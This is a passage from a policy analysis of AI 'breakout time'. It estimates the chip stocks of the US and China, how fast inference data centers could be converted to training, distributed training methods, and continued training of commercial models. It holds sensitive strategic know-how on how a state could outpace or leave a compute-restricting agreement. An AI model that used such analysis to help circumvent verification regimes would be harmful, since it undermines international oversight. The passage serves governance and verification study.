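The time needed to build up a lead depends heavily on the pace of research. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and rivals would act once the lead reached 18 months. The lead here is the time the follower would need, at its own pace, to reach the leader's current level. If the leader starts to progress twice as fast as the follower, it adds the missing 11 months in 11 months. At ten times the follower's pace, it needs about five weeks. The lead could also pass 18 months without anyone breaking out, if the follower lost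 access to chips.

### Whether AI has a threshold at all

One objection to the nuclear analogy applies to all three end points. Iran had no bomb when negotiators calculated its breakout time, whereas the United States and China already have frontier AI projects, inside companies that their governments tolerate. Experts also dispute how many kilograms of uranium a bomb needs, but some amount is physically enough. AI has no comparable threshold that would make a model decisive at 10²⁸ FLOP and harmless at 10²⁷. If this objection holds, AI breakout has no clear beginning or end.

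One reply is to measure breakout time from a frozen frontier. States would agree not to go beyond the best models of a certain date, and breakout time would be how long a state needed to exceed them by a set amount. Gan's model of a pause similarly uses a frozen level. Suppose the largest training run before the freeze took 10²⁷ FLOP and the states set the danger threshold at ten times that, or 10²⁸ FLOP. A cluster of a million H100-equivalents, which is smaller than the largest data center in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, would need about 231 days to reach the threshold at half its peak speed. If algorithms became ten times more efficient during the freeze, the cluster would need about 23 days.

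The reply works as a measure of breakout. It gives analysts a common start and end point, and states can choose the distance between them by convention, much as the IAEA chose its significant quantity. Scher and colleagues use such a convention when they presume that any unauthorized AI development beyond their limits is aimed at superintelligence. But a convention cannot establish that the chosen distance is dangerous, and without a freeze the baseline keeps rising. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run ten times larger than today's largest would be ordinary at the frontier in about 17 months.

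There may also be no single decisive training run. The danger of an intelligence recursion depends on how long and how fast it runs, over many generations of models. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments that don't count towards the final model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though the training itself took less. If so, exceeding a FLOP limit for each run can show that a state has left the tolerated regime, but a breakout estimate should end at a stage of the whole project, such as several months of automated research on a stated number of chips. Breakout would then take longer than any one run, and rivals would have more than one chance to interrupt it.

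## Counting the AI chips in tolerated use

To estimate how much computing power a state could bring to a breakout, an analyst starts with all the AI chips in the country and subtracts those the government could not redirect. Inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges by visiting the plants, but no inspectorate counts AI chips, so the public figures come from company accounts, customs records and satellite images. The most complete are for the end of 2025.

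### The world's stock and who holds it

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Assuming a chip takes three to six months to go from sale to a working data center, only 12 to 16 million of these were running. The stock had tripled in a year. Epoch AI expected it to grow another two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring total sales to 40 to 60 million. Gan's model of a pause assumed fourfold growth, so its breakout times probably shrink somewhat too fast.

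Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed in the low-precision 8-bit format now common in both training and inference. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in this format and about 10¹⁵ in the 16-bit format, the speed used for the training times given so far. The choice of format seldom changes the conversion, because most chips are twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. But peak speed doesn't reflect memory or the links between chips, which also affect how well a chip can train a large model. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

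The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, according to October 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share at less than 5%. An older paper, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), puts China's share at 15% and the United States' at 75%. Its chart for October 2025 shows only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 together, less than a tenth of what chip makers had sold by then. The underlying dataset covers known supercomputers, so China's higher share may reflect which machines researchers had found.

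Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the world total. The US government could therefore reach most of the country's chips by dealing with a few firms.

The owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use many of theirs for purposes other than frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each of five leading developers had at its disposal in December 2025:

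| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the famous laboratories had about 6.1 million chips, or between 38% and 51% of those then running, so counting only theirs would miss roughly half the stock. The rest probably belong to smaller developers and companies that run open models, or are used to recommend posts and advertisements, generate images, or support biology and robotics. The laboratories' share is growing, though. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grew more slowly.

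Outsiders know less about where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of global compute.

### What the chips are doing

An AI developer's chips can be serving customers, running models for its own staff, testing ideas, training a new model or sitting idle. Companies publish little about how they divide their chips among these uses, and OpenAI's division is the best documented. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In 2024 the larger share went to research and development, mostly for experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. By 2025 the split between research and serving customers was about even, which left roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of the year.

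Other companies divide their chips differently. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, which includes paid access to its Gemini models. Meta probably uses about half of its AI compute for recommendations, though Epoch AI describes that estimate as "pretty rough".

These figures are hard to reconcile with the estimate in *AI Sovereignty* that training has recently used nearly 70% of AI data center capacity. If all five leading developers used half their compute for research, as OpenAI did, that research would occupy about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 19% to 26% of the chips running at the end of 2025. Even if the five had used all their chips for training, reaching 70% would have required much of the other half of the world's chips to be training too. Some of those chips were training recommendation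 systems and smaller language models, but 70% still looks too high, and tolerated inference may already use more capacity than training.

### An accounting method

Better figures would require companies to keep records of how they use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose such a system to verify a slowdown in AI development. Each company would log all its computing work in chip-hours, noting who ran it, when, on which type of chip, and with which model or data. It would convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sort the work into categories and estimate how much capacity stood idle. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would check the results.

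The most important distinction is between capabilities work, which helps make models more capable, and everything else. Research that improves both capability and safety counts as capabilities work. The percentages below come from a sample disclosure that Dean and Larsen made up to show the format.

| Category | What it covers | Illustrative share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answers delivered through apps and paid interfaces | 19% |
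| Customer output that feeds training | Answers the company later trains on, directly or in paraphrase | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | Experiments, data generation, training runs and the internal inference behind them | 64% |
| Other R&D | Research that does little to raise capability | 4% |
| Idle | Spares, downtime and new racks awaiting use | 7% |

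Internal inference has no separate row because the method sorts it by purpose. A company's coding agents and the practice attempts in reinforcement learning both run finished models, but both can help build the next model. An agreement that tolerated all inference in the technical sense would therefore tolerate much of automated AI research. To prevent that, the agreement has to define "inference" as something close to "serving outside customers".

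Dean and Larsen admit that it is hard to define exactly what counts as capabilities work. They also argue that a company determined to misreport could defeat their basic method, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. For a developer with a million H100-equivalents, a 6% error would still be 60,000 H100-equivalents.

### Why moving chips into service leaves the stock intact

If a regime bans frontier research and tolerates only service to customers, companies will still own or rent the chips they used for research, and they will want to earn money from them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists two main uses for the freed compute, serving existing models and safety research. Dean and Larsen's second invented disclosure is for a company under such limits. In it, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20% (counting the customer output that feeds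 training), while service rises to 51%.

For a company with a million H100-equivalents, that change would take 460,000 out of capabilities work without removing any from its data centers. If its government later decided to break out, it could reassign those 460,000 and many of the chips that had already been serving customers. The former research chips might be the easiest to reassign, since they would be in buildings designed for training. A rule on use slows progress while companies obey it, so a breakout would start from an older model. But the rule does not reduce the number of chips available once companies stop obeying it, so a breakout estimate has to include the chips that the agreement moved to other uses.

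The shift could become harder to reverse as customers grow to depend on the added service, but how much harder depends on who the customers are. A government might readily cut off a video generator but hesitate to cut off a hospital.

### Corrections to the count

Epoch AI does not subtract chips that companies have retired, so its total includes some that no longer work, but this has little effect on the count. Epoch AI already counts an A100, the generation before the H100, as less than a third of an H100. And if the stock triples each year, removing every chip sold before 2024 would lower the total at the end of 2025 by only about 11%, well within the margin of error.

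Chips specialized for inference need more care, because some lack the memory or fast connections that large training runs require. Before subtracting them, an analyst should check that the total included them. Epoch AI's figures include Amazon's inference chip, Inferentia, but leave out the chips Meta designs for itself. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, much of the video and product recommendation in China runs on specialized hardware, which a count of chips comparable to the H100 would miss.

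A breakout project could not use all of the idle capacity in AI data centers. Epoch AI notes that these data centers typically draw 60–80% of the power they could, partly because of maintenance. A breakout project would also have chips break and would need replacements on hand.

Some Chinese companies rent AI chips in other countries. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Such rentals are legal under current US law, and customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. The chips add to what Chinese companies can do in ordinary times, but in an open breakout the host country could switch them off. An analyst should therefore count them only for the period before the host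 would find out and act.

Within one country, the number of chips to count depends on whether the estimate is for a company or a state. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that may amount to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI may be unable to move those chips to research, but a government with authority over both companies could. Chips that one developer rents from another could also be counted twice by mistake. For example, Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which should be counted only once in the national total.

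Some services would have to continue during a breakout, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. Companies do not publish how many chips these services need. It is less clear whether recommendation systems would have to continue. ChinaTalk observes that on the big Chinese platforms they run day and night with little drop in demand, so a government could not borrow their chips at night. It could suspend recommendations altogether, at great cost to the companies but with little danger to the public.

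The last correction adds smuggled chips to China's total. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to New York Times figures quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. Their holdings grew about 2.2-fold a year, slower than the world's. The newspaper's figures probably exclude smuggled chips, because they draw on Epoch AI's work, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves those chips out of its Chinese total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Including them raises China's stock to between 1.45 and 2.76 million, with a median of about 1.8 million. That median is 9% of world sales, consistent with the 10% share calculated from customs records.

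China's own production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Chinese companies openly held in total at the end of 2025.

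### From total stock to convertible compute

The table applies these corrections to the United States and China, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It counts every running chip as tolerated, leaves out Chinese rentals abroad, and assumes the state has enough time to reassign every suitable chip. The percentages in the last two rows are assumptions for illustration, because no one has measured them.

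| Step (low / high) | US, low | US, high | China, low | China, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | 14.4 | 15.0 | 1.45 | 2.76 |
| Running (60% / 80%) | 8.6 | 12.0 | 0.87 | 2.2 |
| Suitable for training (80% / 95%) | 6.9 | 11.4 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Not needed for essential services (50% / 90%) | **3.5** | **10.3** | **0.35** | **1.9** |

Even the lowest figure, China's 350,000, is three and a half times the size of a cluster of 100,000 that could complete one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about 116 days. The American range is a year old. If the American stock grew two- to threefold in 2026 and the percentages stayed the same, the range would now be about 7 to 31 million.

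For the United States, the high estimate is about three times the low one, and the biggest reason is the last row, the number of chips needed for essential services. Better data could narrow the range for chips that are running or suitable for training. But the number needed for essential services depends on how much disruption a government would impose on its own economy, which a rival cannot learn by counting chips. A cautious rival would therefore plan around the high estimate.

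## Turning inference data centers into training clusters

The time needed to switch chips from serving customers to training a model depends on the data center. Owners built many data centers for both uses, so the switch would require little more than new software and might take days or weeks. Other data centers lack the fast links between racks that a large training run needs, and refitting them would take months. The training run itself would then take additional weeks or months.

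### Links between racks

AI data centers hold their chips in racks. Nvidia's GB200 system, for example, puts 72 chips in one rack and, by Nvidia's specification, connects them at 1.8 trillion bytes (TB) a second per chip. Two slower networks connect the racks. The front-end network carries requests, answers and files in and out, and the back-end network carries data between chips in different racks.

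Inference puts little load on the back-end network, because one rack, or a few, can hold a complete copy of a model and answer requests without the rest of the building. The requests and answers are also small. A million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, take up about 2 megabytes (MB).

Training a large model loads the network far more heavily, because all the chips work on the same set of weights:

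1. Each group of chips takes a copy of the model and a different batch of data.
2. Each group calculates how every weight should change to reduce the model's errors on its batch. These proposed changes are called gradients.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group applies the average to its own copy and starts on the next batch, usually within seconds.

A gradient has one number for each weight, so for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per number, each group has to send about a trillion bytes at every step. Meta (2025) explains in slides for a networking conference that this traffic consists of a few very large, continuous flows, which are more likely than varied traffic to collide on the same path.

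*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives the network speeds for a Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 chips. The back-end network offers each chip 100 gigabytes (GB) a second, twice the speed in Nvidia's reference design, and the front-end network offers 25 GB a second. The table shows how long 72 chips would take to send a one-trillion-byte update.

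| Link | Speed for 72 chips | Time to send the update |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's back-end network | 7.2 TB a second | 0.14 seconds |
| Back-end network in Nvidia's reference design | 3.6 TB a second | 0.28 seconds |
| Meta's front-end network | 1.8 TB a second | 0.56 seconds |
| A very slow link, for comparison | 10 MB a second | 28 hours |

A link of 10 MB a second could carry about five million tokens a second, which is plenty for a rack that serves customers. But a single training update would take more than a day to send. If a step normally takes ten seconds, the whole run would take about 10,000 times as long. The lack of fast links is therefore the main physical obstacle to conversion. A site may have the chips, electricity and cooling for a frontier run, but without fast links the chips cannot train one model together, so some proposals would remove or restrict those links.

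A fast front-end network might partly make up for a missing back-end one. Meta's front-end network runs at a quarter of the speed of its back-end network, which could be enough to train more slowly. But these are the speeds at each chip, and the switches further up the network may not be able to carry traffic from all 83,000 chips at once.

Many inference sites probably have a back-end network already. Meta's cluster can run either training or inference, according to Ardestani and colleagues. Meta planned its power supply around pre-training, the long first stage of training, because no other use is as demanding. Companies do not publish how many of their inference chips are connected to a back-end network, and this is the biggest unknown in estimating conversion time.

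To add a missing back-end network, a company has to install network cards, cables and, in a design like Meta's, three levels of switches. If the AI racks stand among ordinary servers, the company may also have to move them closer together.

### Memory, chips and storage

Training takes more memory than inference. For inference, the chips store the weights, often at one byte each or less, and a working record of each conversation. A common training setup also stores the gradients and their running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights then needs about 16 TB. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has about 14 TB of fast memory, according to figures in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, so the model no longer fits in one rack. Software can spread it over several racks, and the site needs no new equipment if fast links already connect them.

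Nvidia's chips can handle both training and inference, but some companies also use specialized chips. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, announced separate versions of its AI chip, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* explains that the two share a host platform but differ in memory and in how the chips connect. The 8t works in groups of 9,600 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, while the 8i has a new network layout. ServeTheHome (2026) attributes the split to the wider range of work the chips now do, including running newer models that create much more traffic between chips.

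The 8i could probably contribute to a training run, though less efficiently than the 8t. Meta's MTIA chip would be harder to convert. Meta designed it to rank and recommend content and uses it mainly for advertising (Meta, 2025). A state would have to leave such chips out of the project or replace them, which could take many months when chips are scarce. As specialized chips spread, the share of running chips suitable for training could fall below an assumed 80–95%.

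Companies that buy better hardware to run AI agents may also be making their data centers more suitable for training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips, both of which large training runs need.

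Storage is a smaller problem. An inference site has to store little more than its models. A training site also needs fast storage for the data, ordinary processors to prepare it, and room for checkpoints, the saved copies from which a run can restart. Twenty trillion tokens of text at four bytes each take up only 80 TB, though images and video need far more. An existing building could probably house the extra servers.

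### Power, software and failures

Ordinary cloud data centers draw power fairly steadily because they run many small jobs that start at different times. In training, the chips all calculate at the same time and then all wait. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may cut their power draw by 80–95% in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion, which contained a pulse about every 2.5 seconds that at first looked like grid instability.

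An operator can smooth these swings by installing batteries, or by using software that gives the chips pointless calculations while they wait. The software method wastes electricity but needs no new equipment. A government in a hurry might also accept some risk to the grid.

An inference site may have too little power to run all its chips at full speed. Operators could still use the site for training by changing a setting to lower each chip's power limit, though the run would be slower. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that Meta's cluster would do the most work with each chip limited to 80% of its maximum power, since the power saved could run additional chips. A GB200 reads its memory just as fast at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, but 15% slower at 800.

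The software for a very large run is hard to write, but the leading companies already have it. When Meta began training large language models in 2022, it expanded its training jobs from 128 chips to 2,000 and then 4,000 in only a few weeks. Growing from 4,000 to 24,000 and then 129,000 took almost two years, according to Meta, though much of that time probably went into buying chips and preparing buildings. In *Import AI 435*, Clark describes the communication software that Meta built to train on more than 100,000 chips. The largest US government training run that Clark could find used only a few thousand. A state with the companies' software and engineers could probably prepare a linked site in weeks, but without them it could need far longer.

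Failures also disrupt training more than inference. If a machine fails while serving a customer, another can repeat the request. In training, one failed chip can stop the entire job, which often spans thousands of machines (Meta, 2024). Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on a million chips would stop about every three minutes. Meta has since reduced its interruption rate about 50-fold, which suggests that better software and maintenance can solve much of the problem. A newly converted site would also need spare chips and frequent checkpoints.

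The table gives rough conversion times for a site that already has enough power and cooling. Meta's experience supports the times for links and training software, and the others are judgments.

| Difference | What conversion requires | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Links between racks | Nothing if the site has a back-end network, otherwise new equipment | None, or months |
| Memory | Software that spreads the model over more chips | Days to weeks |
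| Chip type | Nothing for general AI chips, replacements for specialized ones | None, or many months |
| Storage | Additional servers | Weeks |
| Power swings | Software, or batteries | Days to weeks for software |
| Training software | Installation and testing | Weeks |
| Failures | Checkpoint software and spare chips | Weeks |

None of these differences requires a new building, though a site might need one if its halls could not support the extra equipment or if the state wanted to bring together chips from many small sites.

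### Conversion compared with new construction

The best-documented large refit is Meta's. To build its cluster of 129,000 H100s, the company emptied five data centers that were serving customers, and it finished "in a matter of months". *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that this meant moving thousands of racks without an outage that users would notice. Switching installed chips from inference to training should be faster, and a government in an open breakout could tolerate outages that Meta had to avoid.

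A site that needs new racks and a new network would take longer. When Epoch AI estimates construction times from satellite images, it assumes that fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network take 150 days from the completion of the roof to first operation. That is a reasonable guess for a full refit, although the old equipment would have to be removed first.

Constructing a new data center usually takes much longer than refitting an existing one, but the fastest new builds take no longer than some refits. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of build times for the very large sites that Epoch AI tracks, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate typical times for a 100 MW data center.

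| Project | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest frontier facility so far | about 4 months | Finke |
| Fitting out a finished building | about 5 months | Epoch AI |
| Fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site | 12 months | Finke |
| First phase of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | 13 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Very large sites, from construction to operation | just over 1 year to 3.6 years | GlobeSt |
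| Typical US site, from approval to first operation | 24 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

The four-month project was probably xAI's Colossus 1, which the company installed in an existing factory in Memphis, so the record time may not include constructing a building. Typical projects take about another year after they start operating to reach full capacity. The estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany. They cover ten countries, but not China.

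Much of the delay in building a new data center comes from supplying it with electricity. In North America the average wait for a large transformer is more than two years. A converted data center already has its transformers and grid connection, so even a slow refit avoids this wait, which a government might struggle to shorten.

Finke recommends, based on the four-month record, that states give four months' notice before they leave an agreement. The recommendation assumes that a country already has enough chips and is only starting to build. A country with linked inference data centers could be training within weeks of its decision.

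### How long the run takes

Once the chips are ready, the length of a training run depends on its size and on how fast the chips work:

Run time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Good clusters may reach 40% or more, but 30% is a safer assumption after a hurried conversion. For a million H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second:

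1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁰) = 1.67 million seconds, or about 19 days

A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 13 months. The largest 2026 run with a published estimate (1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP) would take 50 days. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips. Low estimates of convertible compute at the end of 2025 were 350,000 H100-equivalents for China and 3.5 million for the United States. The smallest number in the table, 130,000, is the size of Alibaba's Zhangbei data center in January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

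| H100-equivalents | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 148 days | 386 days | 8 years |
| 350,000 | 55 days | 143 days | 3 years |
| 1 million | 19 days | 50 days | 13 months |
| 3.5 million | 5.5 days | 14 days | 110 days |

These times assume that all the chips work on one run. Colossus 2 alone is probably large enough for the million-chip example, and the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The larger totals in the table would require several sites to train one model together.

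Converting an inference data center can take longer than the training run. With a million chips, a state could match the largest 2026 run in about nine weeks, including two weeks of preparation. If it instead needed 150 days to refit the site, the total would be about 200 days. A rival would then have more time before the model was finished, and it might notice the trucks and equipment that much of the work would involve.

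A state would probably avoid a run as long as 13 months. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training times, but sees limits to how much longer they can get. One reason is that a run that starts later with better algorithms can finish first. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed tenfold a year, a state that waited six months would need only 122 days for the equivalent of the 13-month run, and would finish almost three months earlier than if it had started at once. With threefold progress, it would finish about three weeks later. Waiting also gives rivals more time to notice the project, so a state under threat might start immediately anyway.

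### Training across distant sites

If no single site is large enough, a state could connect several. Companies are already preparing to train across multiple sites by connecting them with fast links. Meta's one-gigawatt cluster, Prometheus, spans several data center buildings, weatherproof tents and nearby rented facilities, and Meta is adapting its software to train across data centers that are farther apart.

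Researchers have also developed methods that need much less communication. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others only the total change in its weights. The sites average these changes and continue from the result. Later versions compress the changes before sending them.

| Run | Model size | Separate groups | Reported result |
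|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | up to 400 million weights | 8 | Matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion weights | up to 14, on three continents | Chips spent 83–96% of the time computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion weights | about 20 | Updates compressed 146-fold and sent every 30 steps |

The first DiLoCo experiments tested the method on separate groups of chips. The startup Prime Intellect then used it to train INTELLECT-1 across countries. Participants who connected over the internet trained Covenant-72B using SparseLoCo, a successor to DiLoCo.

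Covenant-72B's figures give a rough idea of what these methods could do for a frontier model. An update for a model with a trillion weights would be 4 TB at four bytes per weight, or about 27 GB after 146-fold compression. Sending it at 10 MB a second would take 46 minutes, while the 30 steps between updates would take five minutes if each step took ten seconds. The run would therefore be about ten times slower than with fast links, whereas ordinary training over the same connection would be 10,000 times slower. Between large data centers with a 100-gigabit line, sending the update would take about two seconds and cause almost no delay.

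This calculation covers only the communication and does not show that a frontier model trained this way would be as good as one trained in the ordinary way. Covenant-72B used roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the estimate for the largest 2026 run. It performed similarly to Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Covenant-72B's developers did not train an identical model in the ordinary way for comparison, so nobody can say how much the method reduced quality.

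The feasibility of low-communication training also depends on how many separate copies of the model it requires. A state with five large sites would need only five, fewer than Covenant-72B used, but treating every poorly linked rack as a separate site would require thousands. Nobody has published a frontier-scale run that worked that way. For now, low-communication training is a plausible way to combine a few large clusters, but using it to combine racks without fast links is much more speculative.

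This matters more for China than for the United States. If China had 350,000 convertible chips, the low estimate, spread over sites the size of Zhangbei, a project would need about three sites to use them all. It could connect the sites with fast fiber or train with less communication between them, with an uncertain loss of efficiency.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Reinforcement learning can use poorly linked inference sites much more easily than pre-training can, because most of the work may be inference. A typical cycle has four steps:

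1. Inference chips run the current model, which makes many attempts at each task.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts.
3. A training cluster uses the scores to update the weights.
4. The inference chips receive the new weights and start again.

Only the third step requires chips to exchange gradients quickly. The other steps can run on ordinary inference racks, at the same site or far away. Attempts travel to the training cluster mostly as text, at around 2 MB per million tokens. The new weights are much larger, but the cluster does not have to send them after every attempt. Sending a trillion bytes of weights would take 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second line.

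If generating and scoring attempts took, for example, 80% of the computation, a project with a million chips would need fast links among only 200,000 of them. The other 800,000 could stay in inference data centers. Specialized inference chips such as the TPU 8i would also become useful, because they were designed for this work.

Prime Intellect demonstrated this on a small scale in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Contributors in different places generated the attempts while other machines updated the model. Training continued despite delays because the method can use attempts from a slightly older version of the model. Attempts from a much older version are less useful, so a site with a very slow connection would still contribute less.

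How far a state could get by converting inference data centers depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve a model it already has. If the project needs a new model, it must still pre-train one on chips connected by fast links. An analyst should therefore estimate two totals for convertible compute: the chips with fast links, which can be used for pre-training, and a larger total for reinforcement learning that also includes inference racks without them.

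## Continuing to train an existing commercial model

A state that holds a strong commercial model could improve it instead of pre-training a new one. Developers did this many times in 2025 and 2026, and the best-documented rounds took about two to three months each. Their compute use varied far more, from about 4% to almost 600% of the original run's. The clearest gains came in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is less certain how far a state could raise a model's general abilities this way before needing a new one.

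### The main methods

In continued pre-training, a developer trains a finished model on more text to predict each next token, as in the original run. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, first trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). The company's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a later version trained on another 944 billion tokens, or 6% as many. DeepSeek did this to teach the model to process long texts with less computation, and the benchmark scores stayed about the same.

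More pre-training can also make later reinforcement learning more productive. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the American coding company Cursor gave three copies of a small model different amounts of extra training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting Cursor's own code also earned higher rewards.

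Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. By V3.2, DeepSeek was spending more than 10% as much on all post-training as on pre-training, and had built over 1,800 environments for the model to practise in.

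Distillation costs the least if a stronger model is available. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the text needed to distill DeepSeek's R1 at around 4 billion tokens, while V3's first run used 3,700 times as many. Smaller students learned less, and the loss was much greater on some tests than on others:

| Model | Active weights | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
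|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active weights are those a model uses for each token. Many large models use only a small part of their weights at a time.

Developers can also merge several models into one. Averaging their weights is quick, but the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that it can produce a "see-saw effect", in which a gain in one subject comes with a loss in another. KAT-Coder's developers therefore trained five specialists and distilled them into a single model. DeepSeek did the same for V3.2 with specialists in mathematics, programming and other fields. Its merged model scored slightly below the specialists until further reinforcement learning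 closed the gap. This method could save a state time, because separate data centers can train the specialists simultaneously.

A developer could in principle enlarge a finished model by adding layers and training it further. But when Cursor and DeepSeek wanted a larger model, both trained one from scratch, which suggests that they expected better results that way.

The table compares the costs. The times are for a cluster of 2,000 chips and cover only the final computation.

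| Method | Case | Compute relative to the original run | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6% | 4 days | Cheaper long texts, similar scores |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | 2 days | An early reasoning model |
| All post-training, including merging | DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% | about 6 days or more | Comparable to GPT-5, according to DeepSeek |
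| Distillation | R1 into the 32-billion-weight student | 0.03% of V3's run | about 20 minutes | 87–97% of R1's scores |

The distillation figure uses the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active weight per token. It leaves out the compute needed to generate R1's answers.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor's Composer 2 is a good test of how far one organization can develop another's model. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published in January 2026. It launched Composer 2 on 19 March, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, so the work took at most 11 weeks. But Cursor had trained earlier Composer models and already had much of the software it needed.

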